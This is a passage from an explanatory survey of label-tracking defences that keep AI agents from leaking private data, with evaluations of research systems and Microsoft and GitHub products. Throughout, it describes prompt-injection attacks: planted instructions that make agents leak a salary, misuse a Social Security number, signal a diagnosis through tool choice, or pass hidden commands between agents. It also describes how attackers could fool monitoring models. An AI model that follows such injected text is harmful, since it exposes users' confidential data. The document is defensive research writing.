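Let C be the full context and C′ the context without the restricted documents. The system accepts the less restrictive label if

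U(C) − U(C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. U measures how well a context predicts the answer. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

U = −(p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If every token has a probability of 0.9 with both documents and 0.8 with the handbook alone, U falls from −1.11 to −1.25. The drop of 0.14 is within the 0.2 tolerance that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent test.

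This estimate can be wrong, and injected text can distort it. The protection doesn't depend on its accuracy, because the model answers again without the documents the system dropped. If the system drops the payslip by mistake, the new answer may be incomplete, but it can't quote Ana's salary. An attacker can still block legitimate work by adding distracting documents that prevent the system from finding a less restrictive label.

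The agent test used 40 conversations and two Llama 2 models. A less restrictive label was possible in 20 of the conversations, and the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the models which documents had mattered worked in 9 conversations with the smaller model and 16 with the larger. On questions about news articles, with the smaller model the method improved 57% of the labels that could be improved, but only 39% with the larger.

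With two labels, public and secret, the search takes few extra calls to the model. It can take many more when every document has its own label, because each added document doubles the number of combinations. Fourteen documents give 16,384 combinations. A payroll office with a separate list of readers for each employee could face the same problem.

### Screening the context before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to every step of an agent's work. It divides the agent's history into regions, each with its own label. Before each step, a screener selects the regions that matter for that step. The system joins their labels, masks every region the joined label doesn't cover, and gives the model the rest.

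In the payroll task, a good screener would select neither payslip for the message to the caterer, so RTBAS would mask both and send the message. For Ben's explanation, the screener would select his payslip, and RTBAS would mask Ana's. If a step needs data that the recipient isn't permitted to read, such as a card number for booking a flight, RTBAS asks the user to confirm the call.

The screener can be a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant regions, or a small neural network that uses attention scores. These scores estimate how much worse a model would predict its output if a given token were missing. They come from a small open model, so the network can be used even when a company hosts the agent's main model and keeps its internals private. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

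As in the earlier method, masking limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If the screener overlooks Ben's payslip, the agent can't explain his pay, but it doesn't leak his salary. If the screener selects too much, the user gets an unnecessary request.

Zhong and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake on 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking, which they wrote themselves.

| Method | Asked the user unnecessarily | Failed to ask when the task needed private data |
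|---|---|---|
| Mask all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| RTBAS with a language model | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

The labels themselves were less accurate. The language model identified exactly the right kinds of private data for 70.0% of tool calls. The attention scores did so for 57.3%, barely better than the 56.7% achieved by assuming that every call used all the private data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, screening also roughly doubled the cost, from 1.5 cents per task to about 3, and doubled the running time.

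An attacker can influence the screener's choice because the language model reads the whole history, including any injected text. The attacker might write that the payslips matter for every message, and RTBAS would then ask the user for approval far more often. Users who receive many requests may start approving them without reading them, and an approval overrides the label.

Masking also leaves an implicit flow. Injected text could make the screener treat Ana's payslip as relevant to the caterer's message only if she is underpaid. RTBAS would then hold the message for confirmation if she is underpaid and send it otherwise, so the caterer could learn one bit about her salary. Siddiqui and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because the system reads the restricted documents when deciding whether to release a public answer.

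### Measuring influence inside the model

Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University measure influence from the model's own calculations, using a method called Geometric Information Flow (GIF). For a piece of the context, such as Ana's salary, GIF calculates how much small random changes to the numbers that represent this text inside the model would alter the probabilities of the next token. If the probabilities would barely change, little information flows from the salary to that token.

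In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant's CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction has 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation, as measured by GIF, and the employer's hiring criteria have 27.

Formally, the flow is the mutual information I(U; Y) between the random change U and the next token Y, meaning how much someone who sees Y learns about U. Computing it exactly would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues use an approximation:

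GIF = ½ log₂(1 + τλ₁) + ½ log₂(1 + τλ₂) + …

Here τ is the variance of the random changes, and each λ measures how strongly the output responds to changes in one direction. If τ is 0.01 and only one direction affects the output, with λ = 300, the result is ½ log₂ 4, or one bit.

The researchers proved in Lean that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero.

They call this local soundness, and it applies to tiny changes around one particular prompt, whereas secrecy depends on what the agent would have written for a different salary. Suppose the agent writes "paid enough" because Ana earns 2,840. After a tiny change to the numbers that represent 2,840, the model would still choose the same words with near certainty, so GIF would measure almost no flow. But if Ana earned 1,800, the agent would have written "underpaid". The answer therefore reveals whether her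 salary is above or below the agent's threshold, and the theorem doesn't rule out this leak.

The system the researchers tested uses a faster estimate of the scores to rank parts of the context, highlights the one to three most influential, and asks a second language model whether to allow the agent's action. It doesn't enforce a limit in bits, and there is no proof that the second model will judge correctly. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking text that makes a model break a policy. Such a search could target either the scores or the second model. The tests used attacks from existing benchmarks, which weren't designed to lower a GIF score.

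The next table shows how well the scores alone separated runs with a violation from runs without one, averaged over six models. In the table, 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. In each run, the researchers knew which text was injected or private and checked how much of it was among the 50 highest-ranked tokens.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GIF | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
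| AgentDojo | Injected instructions | 91% | 84% |
| MSB | Injected instructions | 92% | 76% |
| AgentDAM | Leaks of private data | 75% | 57% |

GIF did better than attention scores on all three, but it was much less reliable for private data than for injected instructions. The comparison covers only the ranking, not the masking that protects secrets when RTBAS's screener is wrong.

GIF is more convincing as a way to make a second model's checks cheaper. On the two benchmarks of injected instructions, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched GPT-5.5 when it read the highlighted text instead of the full record, at less than one-eightieth of the cost. The model that computes the scores can also be different from the one running the agent. Computing them with a model one two-hundredth the size of GPT OSS 120B, instead of with GPT OSS 120B itself, changed overall detection accuracy on AgentDojo by less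 than one percentage point. This would let an office check an agent that runs on a hosted model, but the theorem would then apply to the small model, not the hosted one.

### Reading in a branch that the agent discards

APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) keeps the cautious rule of labeling everything after a read instead of trying to estimate influence, but it lets the agent do the reading in a temporary copy of its conversation.

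In the payroll task, the agent could start a branch before opening Ana's payslip and specify the shape of the result, such as a single field called `underpaid` that is either true or false. The branch begins with the main conversation's label, reads the payslip and takes on the label {Ana, Payroll}. APPA checks that the branch's result has the specified shape, passes it to the main conversation and discards the rest. The permitted shapes include yes-or-no values, numbers within set limits and choices from a fixed list, but not free text.

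Checking the format of an answer doesn't make it safe to label public. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that even a choice from a fixed list can carry secret information, so whoever sets up the system must decide which label the result gets. If the payroll office accepts that `underpaid` may be public, the agent can still write to the caterer afterward. A whole number would be riskier, since it could reveal Ana's exact salary.

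The result can be false, like other typed answers. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Some tools read and send data in a single call. If a tool fetches a payslip and emails it to an accountant, the context may still be labeled public when the call begins, and a check of that label alone would let the call through. Before deciding whether to allow the call, APPA therefore adds the label of the data the tool is expected to read. After the call, it checks what the tool returned.

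When APPA blocks a call, it returns a list of available remedies to the agent. The agent might have to finish an earlier step, use a branch, or request approval for that exact call. An approval applies once and leaves the conversation's label unchanged.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 multi-step office tasks. The agents completed 88% to 90% of the 200 runs with each model, and none of the attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% when the researchers removed branches, and to 35% when they removed the suggested remedies instead. Attacks still failed in both cases, so these features mainly help the agent finish its work.

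Two configurations based on FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks against them succeeded. The FIDES policies left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and required approvals, so these results don't fairly rank APPA and FIDES. On AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark, APPA again stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than one FIDES configuration when both used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

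### Labelling the agent's memory

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a paper from September 2026, considers outsiders who persuade an agent to reveal someone else's data. The agent is allowed to hold the data, and no tool is compromised. Instructions to protect privacy often fail here because the model has to recognise a privacy problem in a conversation that the outsider helps write.

The paper's defence, FlowSeal, uses separate software to decide what the agent may write or share. Labels for sensitive records come from existing ownership information, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Once the agent reads a sensitive record, FlowSeal labels the agent's whole memory and intercepts every later attempt to write or share anything. It allows messages to approved recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For other recipients, a second language model receives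 only the protected records and the proposed text, and outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

According to FlowSeal's proof, nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless this second model makes a mistake. The interceptor runs regardless of how the agent interprets the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to prevent the check. But the outsider can influence the text the second model checks, and prompt injection is outside the paper's scope.

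The researchers tested FlowSeal against an attack that disguises a request for private data as ordinary shared work. An agent defended only by instructions to the model leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items and completed 44.7% of ordinary tasks. The next table shows the results for FlowSeal and for versions of it with one part changed.

| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
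|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Second model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Second model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Interceptor switched off | 28.4% | 81.2% |

In the "always block" version, which had no model to make exceptions, over-tainting was so severe that the label on the agent's memory stopped all useful work. The simulated setting contributed, since every recipient was unknown and the data's owner ignored all requests for permission. Even so, the complete version depends on a language model's judgement for nearly everything it permits.

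FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the items across all the attacks in the main tests, but it was overcautious. When the owner was willing to agree to a release, the agent delivered the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences. This was partly because it asked for permission less often. FlowSeal added about two cents to the cost of each run and made the agent 37% slower.

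### When the secret appears in other words

Docker's proxy can search replies for a key because a key works only in its exact form, so there are few versions to look for. A salary is just as revealing when someone rewrites it. A filter that searches for "2840" would miss all of these messages:

- Ana makes two thousand eight hundred and forty a month.
- Ana's pay is a little under three thousand.
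- Ana earns 340 more than Ben, who is on 2,500.

A longer list of patterns could catch the number written out in words, but not every comparison or hint. Some filters compare the meaning of two texts by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* reports that this fails on short or rearranged text. If someone asks whether Ana is underpaid, the reply "no" reveals something about her salary but bears almost no resemblance to her payslip.

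FlowSeal uses a language model because it can recognise many of these cases, but paraphrase is still its main weakness. The model sometimes misses a value that is reworded or placed inside a longer sentence, and sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a protected record by name. Paraphrases made up most of the leaks in *AgentLeak*.

An agent can reveal a secret without writing anything about it. Suppose an outsider gives it a list of possible salaries for Ana and asks it to delete the wrong ones. The agent leaves only 2,840, and a filter that checks only new text misses the leak. A label can still stop it. The agent had to read the payslip to decide what to delete, so its context carries the label {Ana, Payroll}, and the system can block the agent from changing any document the outsider can read.

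Labels don't stop a model from working out a secret from public information. If a job advert gives Ana's pay grade and the company publishes its pay scale, an agent can calculate her salary without opening a restricted file, and the result will count as public. Anything the agent derives from her payslip has to keep the payslip's label, including summaries and calculations saved for a later task. Without the label, a note that Ana earns "a little under three thousand" looks like any other sentence, and a later check that relies on labels won't stop it.

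## How can a secret be tracked across tasks, outside services and several agents?

Data can also lose their labels when they leave an agent and come back. Suppose an agent books a flight and gives the airline the user's passport number. A week later, the user asks the agent to email the booking confirmation to a friend. The confirmation the agent fetches from the airline includes the passport number. A system that tracks labels only within one task has no record that the agent sent the number out, so it labels the confirmation by the fixed rule a developer wrote for the airline's tool. If that rule treats bookings as harmless, the friend receives the passport number.

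*MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memory, points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) likewise classes TACIT as protection for single tasks, not for an agent's long-term memory.

### Booking a flight with GAAP

Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), first released in April 2026, to follow data across tasks. GAAP usually runs on the user's computer, between the agent and every outside service. As in CaMeL, the model writes a plan, and an interpreter carries it out while tracking labels. Booking the flight would go like this:

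1. The model sees the names of the items in GAAP's private data store, but not their values. It writes a plan that looks up `passport_number`.
2. If the store has no such item, GAAP asks the user to enter it. The item's name becomes the label for the number and for anything the plan derives from it.
3. The plan calls the airline's booking tool with the number. GAAP has no rule for this yet, so it asks the user whether the airline may receive the passport number. The user agrees, and GAAP saves the answer.
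4. GAAP makes the booking and adds the disclosure to a permanent log.

GAAP now holds two new records:

```
Permission:  passport_number -> airline.example   allow
Disclosure:  passport_number -> airline.example   3 May, book_flight
```

A week later, the plan for the second task fetches the confirmation. GAAP looks up what it has disclosed to the airline and adds those labels to the result, so the confirmation carries the label `passport_number` again. Before the email goes out, GAAP checks whether Sam may receive every item named in the labels. It finds no permission for the passport number, so it prompts the user.

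GAAP assumes that a service may return anything it has received, so it doesn't search the confirmation for the number. Rewording the number therefore doesn't remove the label, but the user may get an unnecessary question about a confirmation that doesn't contain the number.

The log covers only disclosures made through GAAP. If the user typed the passport number into the airline's website, the log has no entry for it. GAAP still labels the confirmation as output from the airline and requests the user's approval before sending it to Sam, but the request can't mention the passport.

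FIDES and CaMeL put the permitted readers in the label. GAAP's labels only name the data, and a separate table lists who may receive each item, so the user can change a permission without relabeling stored data.

### Describing what a tool receives and returns

To ask a sensible question about sharing data, GAAP needs information about who will receive it. Developers or users supply this information in annotations, which are short descriptions of each tool. The annotation for email identifies the recipient by the address in the "to" field, so GAAP can ask whether one file may go to one address. Without the annotation, it would have to ask whether everything on the user's disk may go to everyone the mail service can reach.

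Annotations also list which inputs a service might return later. An airline may print a passport number on a confirmation, but it should never send back the account password. If the annotation rules the password out, the confirmation doesn't carry the password's label. Without an annotation, GAAP assumes that the service might return any input it received.

Stanley and colleagues wrote annotations for ten tool servers and report that each took minutes. A wrong annotation can remove a label that the data should have kept, so users shouldn't rely on a service's owner to write it. Stanley and colleagues propose a public library of annotations that outsiders can inspect. The library would need constant upkeep. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start forwarding data to another company without the user's approval, while its name and inputs stay the same.

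### Permissions that last

The permission table starts empty and grows as the user answers questions. The user can also allow a disclosure just once or revoke a permission later. Revoking a permission doesn't retrieve data already disclosed, as Zhou and Zhang note, but the user can check GAAP's log to see who has it.

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 100 tasks, with and without the saved answers. GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task with saved answers and 3.8 without them. One early task needed 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them. Real users might see a smaller benefit, because a model wrote 80 of the 100 tasks as variations on the other 20.

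A saved permission covers an item and a recipient, but not a purpose. If the user permanently allows Sam to receive the passport number, injected text could later make the agent send it to Sam for no reason. Allowing the disclosure only once avoids this, but the user has to answer again next time.

### Trusting neither the model nor the prompt

FIDES and CaMeL assume the user's request contains no attack. GAAP checks every disclosure against the user's permissions, even if an attacker has planted instructions in the request or controls the model. It protects only confidentiality, so a misled agent could still book the wrong flight.

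A plan can return some results to the model to get a new plan, which lets the agent respond to surprises that CaMeL's single program can't handle. But the user must first allow the company that hosts the model to receive those results. Every call in the new plan also carries the labels of those results, so over-tainting can build up during a long task.

GAAP also handles implicit flows that CaMeL misses. Its plans consist of tool calls and `if` steps. When an `if` depends on a secret, GAAP labels the steps in both branches, including the branch it skips, until they rejoin. If the user hasn't permitted a call, the plan receives a labelled error and continues, so an outsider can't learn the secret by watching whether the plan stops.

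GAAP doesn't protect what users type into a request, so they have to refer to private data by name, as in "book the flight with my passport number". Item names are public too, so a name like `diabetes_medication` would itself reveal something. GAAP lets the user refuse to create such an item. Stanley and colleagues suggest adding software that removes private data from requests, but users would then have to trust that software as well.

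### How GAAP performed

To test secrecy, Stanley and colleagues assembled 20 tasks, such as ordering food and filling in a tax form, with 48 tools. They paired each task with seven attacks, using GPT-5.6-Sol. In one attack, a planted instruction told the agent to use the item labelled as the user's Social Security number whenever it needed a phone number. Another told it to call one of two tools depending on whether the user had diabetes, so the choice of tool would reveal the answer.

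None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded when a second model reviewed the agent's tool calls, and five succeeded against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes rules for each task from trusted information.

The finding that all attacks were blocked has several limits. The researchers estimate that the attacks were relevant to only 64 of the 140 pairings. They also defined most permissions in advance, whereas a real user might approve a harmful disclosure. They left CaMeL out of the comparison because it would have needed the private data in the prompt and a fixed set of permissions. None of the seven attacks relied on a service returning a secret in a later task, so the disclosure log's main purpose remains largely untested.

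GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks with more unexpected steps. For both benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't account for tasks that would fail if a user refused.

Some failures came from instructions that the model wrote before it saw the data. In one shopping task, the model's plan included an instruction never to repeat the checkout. When the shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt, the agent didn't try again.

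Running AgentDojo and AgentDyn cost $28.25 without protection and $80.78 with GAAP. The average time per task rose from 28 to 188 seconds, mainly because the model wrote long plans with branches that never ran.

### Keeping labels on an agent's memory

A secret can also stay inside the agent between tasks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and copies it into a report three days later. If the memory stores only text, nothing in the second session shows that the forecast was confidential.

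Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that stores every result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. Suppose the payroll officer has the agent fetch Ana's payslip on Monday and asks on Tuesday for an explanation of "the payslip from yesterday". The stored result might look like this:

```
Description:  Ana's payslip for May, fetched on Monday
Label:        payroll-confidential, trusted
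Value:        2,840
```

On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description. It writes a plan that includes a step to retrieve the result, and running that step returns the value together with its label. The description can't reveal the salary because the planner wrote it before the agent fetched the payslip.

SPA checks the whole plan first and runs it only if it breaks no rules. The planner gets one attempt, so it can't revise a rejected plan until it passes. The check applies a condition's label to both branches of an `if`, and variables created in a branch disappear when the branch ends. These rules prevent a skipped assignment from leaking a secret, which can happen in CaMeL.

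Checking so early makes the labels coarse. Ana's and Ben's payslips would get the same label, because SPA must assign labels before it reads either one. The email tool has a single limit on how confidential its inputs may be, whoever the recipient is. A payroll office could allow salaries in emails or forbid them, but it would need separate tools to let Ana receive only her own.

Girrens and Wang tested memory by dividing each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, with later requests depending on earlier results. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

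| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, one request | Tasks completed, several requests | Successful attacks, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label checks on | 29.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Label checks off | 53.0% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks off, planner sees stored values | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

With label checks off, a planner that couldn't read the stored values completed almost as many tasks as one that could, and it retrieved the right earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where the agent had saved one. The label checks reduced task completion far more, mainly because SPA blocks untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted data. GAAP has no such rule, which may be one reason its task completion drops less. An office concerned only with secrecy could relax SPA's trust rules, but Girrens and Wang didn't test the secrecy rules separately.

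The attack figures provide little evidence that labelled memory helps, because few attacks succeeded even when the planner could read everything. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks only weakly test instructions that lie dormant until a later request.

Stored labels also need protection from tampering. *MemLineage* warns that an attacker who can write to an agent's memory can relabel its entries unless the system protects the labels cryptographically.

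### Passing data from one agent to another

Labels can disappear within a single task when one agent hands work to another. *AgentLeak* found that private data leaked more often in messages between agents than in final answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with three GPT-5.2 agents that running CaMeL in every agent doesn't solve the problem.

A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent had a database agent fetch the records, then passed the summary to a third agent that sends messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents' planners didn't read the instruction, because CaMeL kept the records in variables. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so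 its planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". It also breaks secrecy even when there is no attacker, because the third agent's planner and the company that hosts it receive the applicants' details as plain text.

Their system, multi-CaMeL, released in October 2026, splits each request into instructions and data. In the payroll office, a coordinator might ask an email agent to send Ana the explanation of her payslip. The first call below is ordinary CaMeL, and the second is multi-CaMeL:

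```
email_agent(f"Send Ana this explanation: {ana_note}")

email_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'note' to Ana.",
    variables={"note": ana_note})
```

The email agent's planner reads only `message`. When its program runs, it fetches `note` and passes the text unread to the email tool. The interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator can't put the explanation there by mistake. The variable keeps its record of sources and permitted readers, so the email agent can check whether Ana may receive the text.

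Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools in each setting among two to four agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without protection, so its results don't measure how well the defence works.

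Separating the data lowered the completion rate on AssetOpsBench's maintenance tasks only slightly more than CaMeL alone did. The additional drop was 3.2 percentage points on average, and 0.85 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The system guarantees that data from tools can't add steps to any agent's plan, though the data can still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. Because variables keep their records, a payroll office could also enforce the same rules about who can read the data across all its agents. However, the researchers ran every test without such rules, so they measured resistance to injected instructions, not whether the system keeps a salary from the wrong person.

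The guarantee also applies only when the agents form a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one parent and keeps no memory of earlier requests. An agent that did remember them could bring old tool results into its planner's context. Agents that share a memory, exchange messages as equals or take work from a common queue have no single point where an interpreter could separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these arrangements to future work.

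## How practical is this to deploy today?

Credential substitution is the easiest of these methods to adopt because OpenAI, Docker and OpenClaw already offer it. Microsoft and GitHub have built parts of label-tracking software into tools that developers can try, but most of these tools were still experimental in mid-2026. CaMeL, TACIT, LLMbda and GAAP come from research papers, and an organisation would have to connect them to its own systems and maintain them.

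### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Since May 2026, developers have been able to use FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft describes it as experimental and asks for feedback on its design. According to Microsoft's documentation, it worked only in Python as of June, with a .NET version planned.

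The developer labels the data that each tool returns and sets a limit on each tool that sends data out. In the payroll office, the tool that fetches payslips could label them `private`, and the tool that posts to the company's website could have the limit `public`. Once the agent has read a payslip, the library blocks every attempt to post to the website.

These labels are coarser than the ones in Costa and colleagues' paper because they use three levels of secrecy (`public`, `private` and `user_identity`) instead of lists of permitted readers. Ana's and Ben's payslips would both be `private`, so an email tool allowed to send private data could send Ben's payslip to Ana. The developer would have to add a separate check on recipients.

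The library automatically hides only untrusted results, so a salary from the office's own database still reaches the model and the company that hosts it. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES if an agent has no powerful tools, on the grounds that the worst outcome is then a wrong answer, but this overlooks disclosure to the model's host.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email, and the agent's software calls them. Microsoft points out that MCP doesn't define a way to decide whether a particular call should go ahead.

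Microsoft's researchers add labels to a general-purpose metadata field that MCP already provides. Software that doesn't understand the labels can ignore them and still use the tool. Four pieces of software support the scheme so far:

- GitHub's MCP server can label the results of its tools if the developer switches the feature on.
- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting, `FIDES_IFC`, that keeps a label for the agent's context and checks it before certain calls. It covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers.
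- An open-source gateway adds labels and policies to servers that have none. It supports selected tools from Work IQ, Microsoft's servers for services such as email and Teams.
- Agent Framework tracks labels through FIDES, and Microsoft has written code to connect it to the gateway.

For GitHub, most of the secrecy labels follow from existing settings. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the labelling code, which gives a file from a private repository the label "private". When the agent is about to send something, its software looks up who has access to the repository, because the label doesn't list the readers. If a search covers several repositories and one is private, the whole result is private.

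Microsoft hopes to make labels part of MCP itself and plans to work with the protocol's developers on a proposal. The main changes GitHub (2026) highlighted in MCP's July revision concern easier scaling, extensions and faster connections.

### A reply to Marco

One of Microsoft's examples shows how a label leads to a decision. Alex asks an agent to reply to the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarter's sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet.

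The agent reads both emails, which have these permitted readers:

{Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's.

Anything the agent writes next can go only to people on both lists, which leaves {Alex}. Suppose the model now drafts a reply that mentions the sales. In simplified form, the agent's software would send this call for checking:

```
tool:      reply_to_email
to:        Marco
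content:   "Sales this quarter came to ..."
labels:    whole call   untrusted
           content      readers: Alex
```

Microsoft has published a policy for a similar case, messages to a Teams channel. Applied to this email, it would work as follows:

1. The policy engine finds out who would receive the message. For a Teams channel, it fetches the current list of members from the server. Here the only recipient is Marco.
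2. It removes the permitted readers from the recipients: {Marco} − {Alex} = {Marco}.
3. Someone is left over, so the engine returns "ask", and Alex sees a request explaining that the message would reveal information to Marco.

If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the reply's permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco}. Every recipient would then be permitted to read the reply, so the agent could send it without asking.

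The engine compares names and doesn't examine the text, so it would also ask about a reply that said only "See you at lunch on Friday".

The Teams policy makes the same exception for trusted contexts as the email policy in the original FIDES tests. If Alex's company labelled all emails from colleagues as trusted, the agent could send Marco the sales figures without asking anyone. An organisation that wants to catch its agent's own mistakes would have to remove this exception.

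### What GitHub and others block

GitHub also uses labels in Agentic Workflows, a service in which agents handle chores such as sorting bug reports. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the service filters out content from people the project doesn't trust. It also records when an agent has read private data, but at the time of writing it didn't use those records to prevent leaks.

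GitHub Next intends to let an agent read a private repository only if the agent already carries that repository's tag, such as `repo:firm/payroll`, and write only to places that carry all of the agent's tags. A public discussion has no such tag, so an agent that carries one couldn't post there.

In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub's AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported a leak of the kind this rule is meant to stop. An attacker could obtain private data by posting a single message in a public repository. Five days later, GitHub added a setting that turns off a block on data flows from private to public places, so its gateway seems to have had such a block by then, at least in some configurations.

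Several other recent products control what an agent can access or do, but not where the data go afterwards. In September, GitHub let companies limit the files and networks available to its agents in JetBrains programming tools. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes controls that could stop an agent from changing data while still letting it read them. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, in private beta, can block a tool call or record who was responsible for it. The payroll office could not use any of these to check whether an outgoing email contains something derived from Ana's payslip.

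Neither Microsoft's nor GitHub's descriptions of their labels give any adoption figures, so it's unclear how many organisations use them for real work.

### Preparing a payroll agent

An organisation that adopts label tracking has to do most of the work before the agent starts. For the payroll agent, it would have to:

1. Label the data at their source. A payslip tool, for example, should label the month and the salary separately.
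2. Describe how each tool passes labels on. A tool that adds up salaries must combine their labels, while one that returns the office's opening hours can give its result a public label.
3. Write a policy for each tool that sends or changes something.
4. Send every call through the software that checks policies, and close any route around it.
5. Decide what happens after a refusal.

Existing permissions make the first job easier for emails, whose sender and recipients are known, and for repositories with a list of members. Old contracts in a shared folder may have no useful record of who should read them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for such cases, which would keep files and emails that software has classified as sensitive out of the AI assistant Cowork's answers, even if nobody has labelled them.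 Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

For each tool on a new server, Microsoft's gateway needs a description of the output's structure, a short Python function that passes on the labels, and a policy. Developers either write the policy in Rego, a language for access rules, or choose a built-in policy.

Microsoft also suggests a shortcut based on hints that MCP tools can already carry. A read-only tool that doesn't contact the outside world can always run. A read-only tool that does contact it, such as a web search, can run only if everything in the request is public, because the search terms leave the organisation. A tool that can destroy data needs a person's approval. The cautious assumption is that results contain everything in the request, and that any tool requiring a login returns private data. The shortcut saves work, but it depends on accurate hints from the tool's developer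 and gives every private result the same broad label.

A correct policy can also lose its force on the way to the tool that carries it out. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then gives the mail service a general permission to send email. The service correctly accepts that permission for an email to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

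what the controls allow ⊆ what the approved policy allows,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. The email to Bob is on the left but not on the right. Either the mail service or something in front of it has to check the recipient and the content.

Developers also need to plan for blocked actions, since a blocked agent may leave a job half done. Microsoft's library can return an error to the agent or ask the user whether to override the block. Developers can also turn off blocking while keeping the labels active, then check the audit log to see what the library would have blocked.

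### When a label is wrong

Labels that are too loose are harder to notice than labels that are too strict. If the tool that returns the public holiday calendar labels it `private`, the agent can't post the dates on the company's website, and somebody complains. But if Ana's payslip is marked `public`, every summary and calculation based on it is public too, so every check passes and nothing seems wrong until the data leaks.

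A trial run with blocking turned off logs harmless messages that the library would have stopped, but it doesn't reveal when a salary has been mislabelled as public. To test for that mistake, the payroll office could put a made-up salary in the database and check whether the agent can post it publicly.

Missing labels are a particular risk because the software has to fall back on a default. Microsoft's May announcement and its documentation differ on whether unlabelled results count as trusted, but both treat them as public. The documentation describes the default as safe because data from a tool that someone forgot to label count as untrusted, which helps against injected instructions. The default is unsafe for secrecy, however, because salaries from an unlabelled payroll tool would be treated as public. Developers can change the default, and an office with mostly confidential data probably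 should.

A label can also go missing during normal operation. GitHub's code for reading issues (threads where people report bugs) omits the label if it can't determine whether the repository is private. An agent that treats unlabelled data as public could post a private discussion on a public page.

Wrong tool descriptions cause similar problems. Zhou and Zhang point out that listing effects a tool can't have may block permitted work, while omitting a real effect may let data leak.

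### Asking for approval too often

If the software asks Alex about every reply to Marco, including the one about lunch, Alex may start to approve the requests without reading them. Microsoft warns that constant approvals make people less vigilant, and *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) calls the problem request fatigue. The study that paper cites is about fatigue in crowdsourcing, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent's users stop paying attention.

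Better information in the request would help. Microsoft's library shows the user which tool it stopped and which label caused the problem, but a message like "`send_email` blocked: `private`" doesn't include whose data are involved or who would receive them. The Teams policy gives a more useful reason because it lists the people who would learn something new, although it lists them by user number.

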